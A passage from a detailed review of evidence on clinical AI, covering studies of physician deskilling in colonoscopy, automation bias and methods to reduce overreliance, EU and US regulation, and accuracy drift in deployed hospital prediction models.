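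Henry and East raised a different objection in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). The doctors had found more of the most serious growths without the software. The figures for high-grade adenomas, whose cells look closest to cancer, were 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it. For invasive cancers, they were 1.8% and 0.7%. Henry and East suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths.

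Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) argues that the numbers were small and that the patients probably differed in ways the matching had missed. The cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, large enough that a doctor would hardly need software to see them. For all advanced growths combined, the detection rates were 4.7% without AI and 4.1% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The counts in the reply weaken the objection further. Doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, in groups of 2,356 patients each. If no patient had more than one, that is 3.4% and 3.1% of patients, which is almost the same. The published percentages seem to be shares of all the growths found, and because doctors found more growths with AI, the serious ones made up a smaller share. The gap in cancers is harder to dismiss, with 31 found without AI and 16 with it. Chance alone would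 produce a difference that large only about 3 times in 100.

But this dispute is about whether the software makes doctors worse while they are using it. If they did find more cancers without it, that is little evidence that they had lost their unaided skill.

### After the software is removed

The best test so far of what happens after doctors stop using the software comes from Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) follows 13 doctors at three clinics before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

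Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. They found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The odds ratio comparing the period after with the period before was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). At the bottom of that range, their detection rate would have fallen to about 23%. The trial therefore makes a lasting drop as large as the Polish one unlikely, but a loss of three or four percentage points is still possible.

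| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 53, no beginners | 13, of whom 7 inexperienced |
| Centres | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| When doctors worked without AI | On alternate days, in the first months of use | In other rooms, over three years | After the software was gone |
| What counted as success | An adenoma | An adenoma | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
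| Unaided detection | Fell by 6 points | No decline | No significant change |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using the software on other days, and that the effect wears off once the software is removed. This would fit a loss of effort much better than a loss of ability. But it doesn't explain the Japanese result, because those doctors also alternated between working with and without AI. The Japanese doctors may have slackened at first and then recovered, or the Polish patients may have been different.

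The choice of outcome could matter too. The Norwegian researchers counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, while the Polish decline seems to have been in less advanced adenomas, many of which are small. Doctors could be missing more polyps under 5 mm without any change in the Norwegian figures.

On balance, these studies provide little evidence that experienced endoscopists lose their ability to find polyps. A temporary loss of attention is more plausible, but the evidence for it comes from one study with a serious problem in how it selected patients. Sánchez, whose search found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, calls that evidence an early signal. Colonoscopy may also be a poor guide to the rest of medicine. An endoscopist using the software still has to steer the instrument and look at the screen, so she keeps practising most of the task, while a doctor who lets an LLM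 list the possible diagnoses may not be practising that task at all.

### Trainees

Trainees are at greater risk because they still need practice to acquire the skill. *Ontological deskilling*, an article on expertise in precision medicine, summarises the usual argument that people learn a skill through repetition and correction, and that delegating the task to a machine takes away opportunities for both. However, software can also provide correction, for example by marking a polyp that a trainee has just missed and might otherwise never have known about.

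The software clearly helped the seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. They found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before using it, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards, so they seem to have kept about half of the gain.

That impression is misleading because three of the seven trainees did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, and those three had found fewer polyps from the start. The other four's detection rate barely changed, from 37.5% before the software to 38.8% after it. The adjusted odds ratio for the whole group was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). The trainees seem to have performed better with the software but lost that gain when they stopped using it. Since trainees normally improve with practice, no change over more than a year could mean that the software held them back, but the trial had no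 comparison group of trainees who worked without it throughout.

Some evidence suggests that training with AI can help clinicians later. Okumura's reply cites a retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues (2025), which found that using detection software early in endoscopy training improved the quality measures of trainees' future colonoscopies. A retrospective comparison is weak support because groups of trainees can differ in teachers, patients and aptitude as well as software.

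In the cleanest experiment on learning, described by Lenharo, researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked 52 software engineers to do a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on what they had learned. The engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%, and the AI users did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors. The trial shows that people can finish a task with AI and understand less of what they have done, but it covered only one task with a quiz straight after it, so it can't show what happens over years of training.

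Medical education needs the same kind of test. The rheumatology trial mentioned earlier compared students with and without an LLM, but only while the first group could still use it. To find out whether those students had learned any rheumatology, researchers would have to give both groups new cases a few weeks later, without the LLM.

### What clinicians fear

In a survey of American health workers published in June 2026, 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses were concerned about deskilling from overreliance on AI (*2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report*). The survey's publisher, Wolters Kluwer, sells reference tools to clinicians. The question was "How concerned are you about deskilling?", so the answers measure worry. Nobody tested the respondents' skills or asked them to describe a skill they had lost.

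Patients answered similarly, with 68% concerned, although very few of them can have seen how well their doctor works without AI. This suggests that the survey measured general unease more than anything people had observed at work.

The AMA survey from earlier in 2026 found that 88% of physicians were concerned about skill loss, including those who were only "mildly" concerned. Doctors with less than ten years in practice were more worried than their more experienced colleagues. mHealthSpot's *Physician use of AI doubles to 81%* reports that 70% of doctors in the same survey worried about medical students and residents losing skills. Their concern for trainees is reasonable, but agreement among doctors is not a substitute for the missing trials.

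### Which skills are worth keeping

Losing a skill might not matter if nobody needs it any more. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive quoted by Tanner, used to worry about how young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would deal with complications, because "they don't know how to open the abdomen." Fifteen or twenty years later, he says they don't need to, because improved technology can handle many of those complications without open surgery.

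Keeping up a skill by practising without AI takes time that a doctor could spend learning something else, and if the tool is good, some patients get a worse examination while she practises. The case for letting the skill lapse becomes stronger as models improve. In the earlier dermatology example, once the program was clearly more accurate than the doctors, their review made the results worse, so there would be little reason to spend years training people to do it.

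But the comparison with open surgery has a weakness. When a keyhole operation goes wrong, the surgeon can usually see the bleeding and send for someone who knows how to open the abdomen, but there is no such sign when polyp software misses a growth. Only the endoscopist might notice, and to do so she needs the skill that the software was supposed to make unnecessary. In Chehade's story, the technology eventually caught up, but patients who had complications before then still needed a surgeon who could perform open surgery.

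Van de Sande and colleagues compare clinical AI to calculators and autopilots. They accept that doctors will lose some skills, provided that hospitals preserve the ones needed when the automation is missing, faulty or misleading. The calculator is a poor comparison because a clinical model can become less accurate when the population changes, while a calculator doesn't. The autopilot is a better comparison but a less reassuring one. In their reply, Budzyń and his co-authors cite research in which heavy use of automation weakened pilots' manual flying.

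Poon, who raised the worry about deskilling at the same event as Chehade, asked which skills doctors need to retain. The answer depends on what the tool does reliably, which is often less than the whole task. Polyp software marks growths that appear on the screen. Levartovsky and Kopylov point out in another letter about the Polish study that current systems don't warn the doctor when she has left part of the bowel wall unexposed or pulled the endoscope out too quickly. They also cite evidence that the software helps little with serrated lesions, growths that look different from ordinary adenomas and can also lead to cancer. For an endoscopist who uses the software, getting worse at spotting small adenomas in plain view would therefore do much less harm than getting worse at exposing the whole bowel or recognising a serrated lesion.

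## Methods for preventing overreliance

Doctors who have kept their unaided skills can still accept a wrong recommendation if nothing prompts them to use those skills. Researchers have tried to prompt them by explaining the advice, showing the system's confidence level, hiding its least reliable output, asking for the doctor's opinion first, and warning or training doctors. Any of these methods could also make doctors doubt good advice, so a fair test has to include both right and wrong recommendations.

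### Explanations

An explanation should make advice quicker to check. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous because its border is irregular, the doctor can look at the border. The heatmaps in the respiratory failure experiment did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. But heatmaps are hard to interpret, and written reasons might work better.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared several ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis of a skin photograph. Participants saw the diagnosis with its confidence level alone, or with a heatmap, similar images that had the same diagnosis, or a paragraph written by an LLM.

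The 623 lay participants judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them, and participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with its help.

| What lay participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
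| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With an LLM's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The LLM's paragraphs made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Overall accuracy still rose most with the paragraphs because the AI was usually right, although the differences between formats could be due to chance. If people responded the same way to a weaker AI, the paragraphs would lead to higher accuracy than the bare prediction as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But that calculation counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, and most of the improvement in the experiment came from recognising harmless moles.

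The LLM received another model's prediction and wrote a justification for it, even when the prediction was wrong. When the other model misclassified an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, the LLM wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues found that the LLM rarely invented features, but it often relied on ones that were only partly present or hard to see.

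The 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of naming the skin condition in each photograph, and without AI their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. AI raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with the LLM's explanation, but this difference could also be due to chance. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy.

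Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports this as clinicians catching the AI's errors. They may well have done so, but the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could hardly have lowered their accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also gave the same task to 320 medical students. More students than physicians were "deferential", meaning that they got cases right only when the AI did. This measure doesn't separate reliance from lack of knowledge. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have roughly a three-in-four chance of missing every one of the two or three cases the AI got wrong, and would then look deferential. A more useful result for physicians is that the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the LLM's explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI.

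Specialists have more knowledge to draw on when judging an explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with plain AI support and 82.7% when the support included explanations. Thirty-four did better with the explanations and 20 did worse.

The format of a written explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from short case descriptions and scans. A control group worked without an LLM. The others got GPT-4's output as an answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

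| | Gain over no LLM (95% confidence interval) | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was right. For the ranked list, following GPT-4 means choosing its top suggestion.)

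Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the LLM's errors. It may help compared with a ranked list, but radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who got the brief answer. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant, so the radiologists seem to have benefited at least partly from more accurate advice.

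The results for the ranked list are more worrying, because a list of possibilities looks like the cautious choice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five named diagnoses makes doctors think the list is complete, so they stop thinking of others. However, the wrong answers occurred in different cases in each format, which may explain some of the gap.

The step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the brief answers. The extra text takes about half a minute per patient to read at an ordinary speed.

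### Confidence cues

A long explanation takes the same effort to read whether the advice is right or wrong. A confidence cue is meant to direct that effort by showing doctors which recommendations to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the follow-up trial by Qazi's group, tested such a cue on 72 physicians in Pakistan who were already trained in using LLMs. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of these recommendations.

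In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, half the physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the study's registered plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the platform averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings are 100%.

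Physicians who got the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In an earlier trial by the same researchers, flawed recommendations lowered scores by 14 points, so the cues may have prevented a substantial part of the harm. But the physicians got both cues together, so it's unclear whether the traffic light or the accuracy figure helped. It's also unclear whether the cues made physicians doubt any of the sound recommendations, because the published abstract gives only one average for all six cases.

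The traffic light could do harm if it misses too many of the LLM's errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an LLM gives bad advice in 100 cases and doctors without a light catch 50 of these errors. With the light, they catch 90% of the errors marked red, but they relax when it is another colour and catch only 10% of the rest. If the light turns red for 80 of the 100 errors, doctors catch 74. If it turns red for only 30, they catch 34, fewer than without the light. In this example, the light has to flag more than half of the errors to help.

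A light may flag fewer errors in practice than it did in the trial. The researchers inserted the mistakes into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three models were judging errors that none of them had made. An LLM may well be confident in a real mistake of its own, and other models trained on much of the same text may agree with it. One of the three models, GPT-5.1, was also judging advice from its own product, ChatGPT. Requiring complete confidence from all three models for a green light is a sensible precaution, but it probably makes green lights rare, so orange covers diagnoses ranging from solid to shaky.

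The doctor needs only a glance to check the light, plus whatever time she spends on the cases it marks. A false red light wastes her time and may lead her to drop a correct diagnosis.

### Withholding doubtful advice

Doctors can also ignore an accurate warning. In a crossover experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals in China each checked 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament twice, once with AI support and once without, at least two weeks apart. The AI showed its diagnosis with a confidence level and a colour bar. Beforehand, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of right and wrong AI diagnoses and told them to be careful when the AI's confidence was low.

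With the AI, the clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, which was higher than the AI's own accuracy of about 91%. Average reading time fell from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds per scan. But in 132 of the 8,000 readings, a clinician who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong diagnosis. These were about a quarter of the readings in which the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right alone.

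Many of these harmful changes happened when the AI's displayed confidence was only 25%. The warning was correct, and the clinicians had been told to take it seriously, but they followed the AI anyway. When the researchers interviewed 20 of them afterwards, all denied that the AI had misled them.

The researchers therefore proposed hiding the AI's diagnosis when it is more likely to mislead than to help. They modelled how often its output corrected or misled clinicians, and found that it did more harm than good when the predicted probability was between about 10% and 88%. Sixteen of the 200 scans were in that range. If clinicians had read those 16 without AI, it would have misled them 77 times instead of 132, but they would also have missed 27 of its 833 useful corrections. Their total errors would have fallen by about 9%, from 290 to 265.

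That modest gain is also an optimistic estimate. The researchers combined each clinician's answers from the two rounds instead of repeating the readings with the advice hidden, and they used the same data to choose the range and estimate the benefit. Clinicians might learn that a withheld diagnosis marks a hard case, which could be useful, or they might mistake it for a sign that nothing is wrong.

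Hiding advice probably suits a weak AI better than a strong one. In the simulations in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, hiding poor predictions helped more when the human was more accurate than the AI, and showing everything worked better when the AI was more accurate. A hospital would therefore have to recalculate what to hide after each upgrade. The method takes almost no time during a consultation, since clinicians just read a few more scans unaided, but somebody has to collect readings with and without AI to set the range of predictions to hide.

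### Who gives an opinion first

Having doctors write down their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's should reduce overreliance, because they can then compare the two. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may never form her own. Another method is to have the AI criticise the doctor's reasoning instead of simply supplying an answer.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested these ideas with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The senior author, Eric Horvitz, is Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The cases and scoring were the same as in Goh's trial, where access to GPT-4 had made little difference. One group pasted each case into the system and saw its diagnoses before answering. The other group answered first, using conventional resources, then pasted in the case and their answers and decided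 whether to revise them. The system also produced a table comparing its diagnoses with the physician's, with a critique of each.

| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone, before seeing the AI | 75% | not reported |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then physician | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | not applicable |

Physicians scored higher than with conventional resources whether they saw the AI's output first or answered first. The difference of about 3 points between the two workflows could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Physicians who answered first took about a minute longer per case. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but it grew to a minute and a half and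 became significant when the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions.

This is weak evidence about overreliance because the researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice. When the advice is good, a workflow that makes people follow it more closely will usually raise scores. A test with wrong advice could favour the other order. After seeing the AI's advice, physicians who had answered first improved their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases but lowered it in 8%, so answering first didn't fully protect them.

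The trial can't isolate the effect of the critique either. The system displayed the critique automatically to physicians who had answered first but made it optional for the others, and no group got GPT-4's diagnoses without access to it. In about 10% of cases in the physician-first group, the system failed to show the comparison.

When physicians answered first, their diagnoses also influenced GPT-4's, even though it had been instructed to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. A second opinion that copies the first is little use for catching errors, and it may be harmful if the physician takes the agreement as confirmation. The obvious solution is to withhold the physician's answer from the model until it has completed its own analysis.

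Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over Goh's trial to the customised workflow. That may be right, but the physicians in their trial were also more used to generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in Goh's.

The skin study by Xu and colleagues also varied whether participants saw the AI's prediction before or after making their own judgment, and it did include wrong predictions. Once participants had seen the same information, accuracy was about the same in either order, among both lay people and physicians. Seeing the AI first generally increased the share of participants who deferred to it. The increase was 19 percentage points for physicians with LLM explanations, but the measure has the flaw described above, and the increase among lay people wasn't significant. Xu and colleagues call this "clear evidence" for putting the human first, but that claim is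 too strong for these results.

Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. So committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion may protect doctors from bad advice but make them less willing to accept good advice. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right and whether the hospital wants doctors to practise forming their own diagnoses.

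### Warnings and training

A warning takes a few seconds to read, less time than the other methods require. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested the wording of a warning on 175 university students. The students classified 60 invented tissue samples as healthy or diseased according to which of two cell colours was more common. An AI suggested an answer for each sample. It was right about 50 samples and wrong about the ten that had one particular mixture of colours. The students then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

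| What students read about the AI | Errors on the affected mixture, with AI | Errors on the same mixture, after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |

Students who read about the AI's errors were the least likely to copy them. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy, but the difference between those two groups could be due to chance. The only groups that differed significantly were the students who read the 20% figure and those who read nothing, and they differed only in the second half of the samples with AI support.

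The uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, fairly close to the true figure of 17%, and the other two groups were further off. The uninformed students still followed the AI's bad advice. This suggests that the warning worked by making students pay more attention to each suggestion, since it didn't give them a more accurate idea of the AI's reliability.

In another experiment by Vicente and Matute, a general warning about errors and bias also helped. But in a third, people who were warned still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without it. The task was easy enough that students could see the right answer if they looked, and the warning did not affect their accuracy when the AI's advice was right. A doctor facing a rare disease may not be able to tell which advice to doubt, so a general warning could make her reject good suggestions.

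Training can tell doctors more than a single sentence can, but it is largely untested as protection against wrong advice. Every physician in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had taken a 20-hour course, and every clinician in the knee MRI study had a short lesson, so neither study measured how much the training helped.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI (2026)* describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students that combines a lecture on AI's limits with diagnostic practice using a chatbot. To test whether such an exercise works, researchers would have to randomly assign some students to it, then give all the students both right and wrong advice several months later. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* examined earlier reviews of the subject and found that they mostly recommended measures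 such as training and human oversight without assessing how well they worked.

### Practice without AI and tracking acceptance

None of the studies described here tested whether regular practice without AI preserves skill, though the idea is reasonable because people generally keep skills they use. But if an endoscopist practised by doing 50 of her 500 yearly colonoscopies without the software, she would find adenomas in about four fewer patients a year, a rough estimate based on the detection rates in the 2024 meta-analysis of colonoscopy trials mentioned earlier.

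Radiologists could practise without AI on old scans with known outcomes, which would put no patient at risk and would show how accurate they are unaided. However, this takes paid working time. Radiologists may also concentrate harder on a test than on routine scans, so the practice would preserve their ability but not necessarily their habit of looking carefully.

Hospitals can also track how often clinicians accept a tool's recommendations. Software can record this automatically, but nobody has shown that tracking it reduces overreliance, and the overall rate can barely change as overreliance grows. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and a radiologist accepts 97% of the right ones. If she also accepts 6 of the wrong ones, her overall acceptance rate is 95.7%. If she becomes less careful and accepts 12 of the wrong ones, the rate rises to only 96.3%. A hospital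 could easily miss that increase, although she now accepts twice as many wrong recommendations.

A sudden jump in a clinician's acceptance rate would be worth investigating, but the number of wrong recommendations they accept is more informative. To measure it, a hospital has to check a sample of cases against later test results or the judgment of an independent reader who can't see the AI's answer. Since most recommendations are right, the sample has to be large. Deliberately inserting wrong advice would be faster but hard to justify with real patients, so hospitals would have to use old cases.

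### What the law requires

*Beyond Automation* summarises Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which says that developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system when necessary. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

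Under the EU AI Act, diagnostic AI usually counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body. As of December 2026, the Act's duties for high-risk AI do not yet apply to such devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies them from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by a year.

Article 14 requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. The clinicians in the knee MRI study knew that the AI made mistakes but did not realise that it had misled them. *Beyond Automation* argues that a clinician also needs enough time, information and independence to challenge the system, which demands more than an on-screen warning. Vicente and Matute point out that current laws don't define what adequate human supervision involves.

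The United States addresses overreliance through its definition of a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a device if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images isn't eligible, so programs that read mammograms or detect polyps are regulated as devices.

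The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cited automation bias in its 2022 guidance as a reason to interpret the exemption narrowly. It warned that people are more likely to over-rely on software that gives a single answer instead of a list of options, and that urgent decisions increase the risk because they leave little time to check. The agency issued more permissive revised guidance in January 2026. It said it would generally not enforce device requirements for software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

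The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues casts some doubt on the earlier preference for lists, since radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses far more often when those diagnoses topped a list than when they appeared alone. The requirement that doctors can review the basis for a recommendation is also limited, because an LLM can give a plausible explanation for a wrong diagnosis, as it did for the irregular mole. A doctor may mistake reading this explanation for checking the advice.

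## How deployed models lose accuracy

Several of these safeguards work only if the hospital knows how accurate its tool is. For example, to hide the knee diagnoses most likely to mislead, a hospital has to identify them from past readings, which may be a poor guide to next year's. Most clinical prediction models are fixed formulas that give the same output for the same input until somebody updates them, but they can still lose accuracy through drift.

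### What changes around a model

Vanderbilt University Medical Center runs a program that estimates a patient's risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis et al., 2022) tracked the program's *number needed to screen*, the number of flagged patients staff have to assess to find one who has the outcome. In the program's first year, the typical monthly figure was 19. In February 2021 it jumped to 136, so the share of correct flags fell from about 5% to under 1%.

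The cause was a change in the patient mix. Vanderbilt had started running the program on a much broader group of patients, among whom suicidal behaviour is presumably rarer. Among the kind of patients the program had covered from the start, the number needed to screen was 22, almost the same as before. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, call a change in patients' characteristics *covariate shift* and a change in how common the condition is *label shift*. The expansion at Vanderbilt probably involved both.

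*Concept shift* is a change in the link between a patient's signs and the outcome. If a new guideline lowers the blood pressure at which doctors diagnose hypertension, patients with readings between the new and old thresholds are now diagnosed with it, and a model trained on diagnoses made under the old guideline will miss them.

COVID-19 may have caused a concept shift for sepsis scores, because fever and rapid breathing could now come from a virus that was absent from the scores' training data. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a score sold by the health record company Epic Systems. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after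 nurses reported getting too many.

Hospitals had also cancelled routine operations, so their remaining patients were sicker, but that can't explain the whole increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients with alerts only to about 14%. It also would not have increased the number of alerts per day, which rose by 43%. The new arrivals may have been very ill, though. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct, so their figures show a heavier burden on nurses but don't establish that the model had become less accurate.

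Changes in coding or equipment can alter the data even if the patients stay the same. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* gives the example of a hospital that switches laboratory providers. If the new laboratory's analyser reads slightly higher, every patient's kidney function will appear slightly worse in the model's input data. *Evaluating Model Performance* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) cites a study of intensive care records in which a new record system in 2008 coincided with sudden falls in the AUC of models that predicted death.

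Imaging equipment can have the same effect. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammogram reader on images from British screening services. The AI would have recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine, compared with 6.3% for an older model, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026), which covered 498 British machines, found that image-processing versions and settings varied across the country and that software versions changed over time. The audit did not test how much this affects AI.

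### Correct ranking, wrong risks

Better treatment can make a model's predicted risks wrong while it still ranks patients correctly. Suppose a model predicts the risk of death after heart surgery and is well calibrated at launch. Over the next ten years, improvements in surgery halve every patient's risk, but the model still displays the old figures. (These numbers are invented.)

| Risk group | Predicted risk | Patients | Deaths at launch | Deaths ten years later |
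|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25% | 200 | 50 | 25 |
| Low | 2.5% | 800 | 20 | 10 |
| All | 7% | 1,000 | 70 | 35 |

The same calculation as in the earlier sepsis example gives the AUC. At launch, a high-risk patient who died outranks 91.9% of survivors, counting ties as half, and a low-risk patient who died outranks 41.9%. Ten years later, the figures are 90.9% and 40.9%. In both years, five in seven of the deaths are in the high-risk group, so:

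AUC at launch = 5/7 × 0.919 + 2/7 × 0.419 ≈ 0.78

AUC ten years later = 5/7 × 0.909 + 2/7 × 0.409 ≈ 0.77

A hospital that checked only the AUC would see almost no change, even while its surgeons were telling high-risk patients they had a 25% chance of dying when the true figure was 12.5%. Some of those patients might refuse an operation that would have helped them.

Something similar happened to EuroSCORE, a real model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe its record over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 its average prediction was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, partly because patients were older, but deaths had fallen to 2.8%. The model had gone from overestimating the risk by about a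 third to nearly tripling it, while its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. (A model that prompts effective treatment can cause this kind of error itself.)

A fixed cut-off can also become wrong even when the model still ranks cases as well as before. In 2023 Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammogram reader silently at 12 London sites, with a cut-off chosen from 2016 data. Its AUC for cancers found at screening was 0.98, the same as on the older images. But at the two screening services involved, it would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The researchers raised the cut-off after about two weeks, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

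### The Pennsylvania model in the pandemic

Oncologists at the University of Pennsylvania use a program that estimates the risk that a cancer patient will die within 180 days. If the risk is at least 10%, the program prompts the doctor to consider talking with the patient about what they want from treatment and at the end of life. KFF Health News reports that during the pandemic the program got "7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die".

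That figure seems to come from a misreading of *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which analysed 237,336 appointments from 2019 and 2020. The share of appointments that the program classed as high-risk fell by 6.8 percentage points, from 35.0% before the pandemic to 28.2% in the second half of 2020. Overall mortality was similar, so a fall in deaths does not explain the drop.

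The loss of accuracy was larger than 7 points. The program identified 58.8% of the patients who went on to die within 180 days before the pandemic (95% confidence interval 55.8 to 61.9), but only 42.3% in the later period (36.8 to 47.8). These figures use each patient's first appointment in the period. With a randomly chosen appointment instead, that share fell from 71.5% to 59.8%.

For every 100 patients in their last six months of life, doctors received roughly 12 to 17 fewer prompts than before. Parikh told KFF Health News that the tool failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that might have spared a patient unnecessary chemotherapy. Some doctors probably had these conversations without a prompt.

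Missing blood tests are the main suspected cause. The program relies on laboratory results from the previous six months, and patients who stayed at home had fewer of them. The share of appointments with no recent tests rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. In the later period, the average predicted risk was 1.5% without recent tests and 14.0% with them.

By a rough calculation from those averages, if the share without tests had stayed at 17.7%, the average prediction in the later period would have been about 11.8% instead of 11.0%. The average was 13.2% before the pandemic, so missing tests explain only about a third of the fall. Video and telephone appointments, which rose from almost none to 26.4%, also had lower predicted risks, but only by about one percentage point. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that changes they couldn't measure, such as in how advanced the cancers were, may have contributed.

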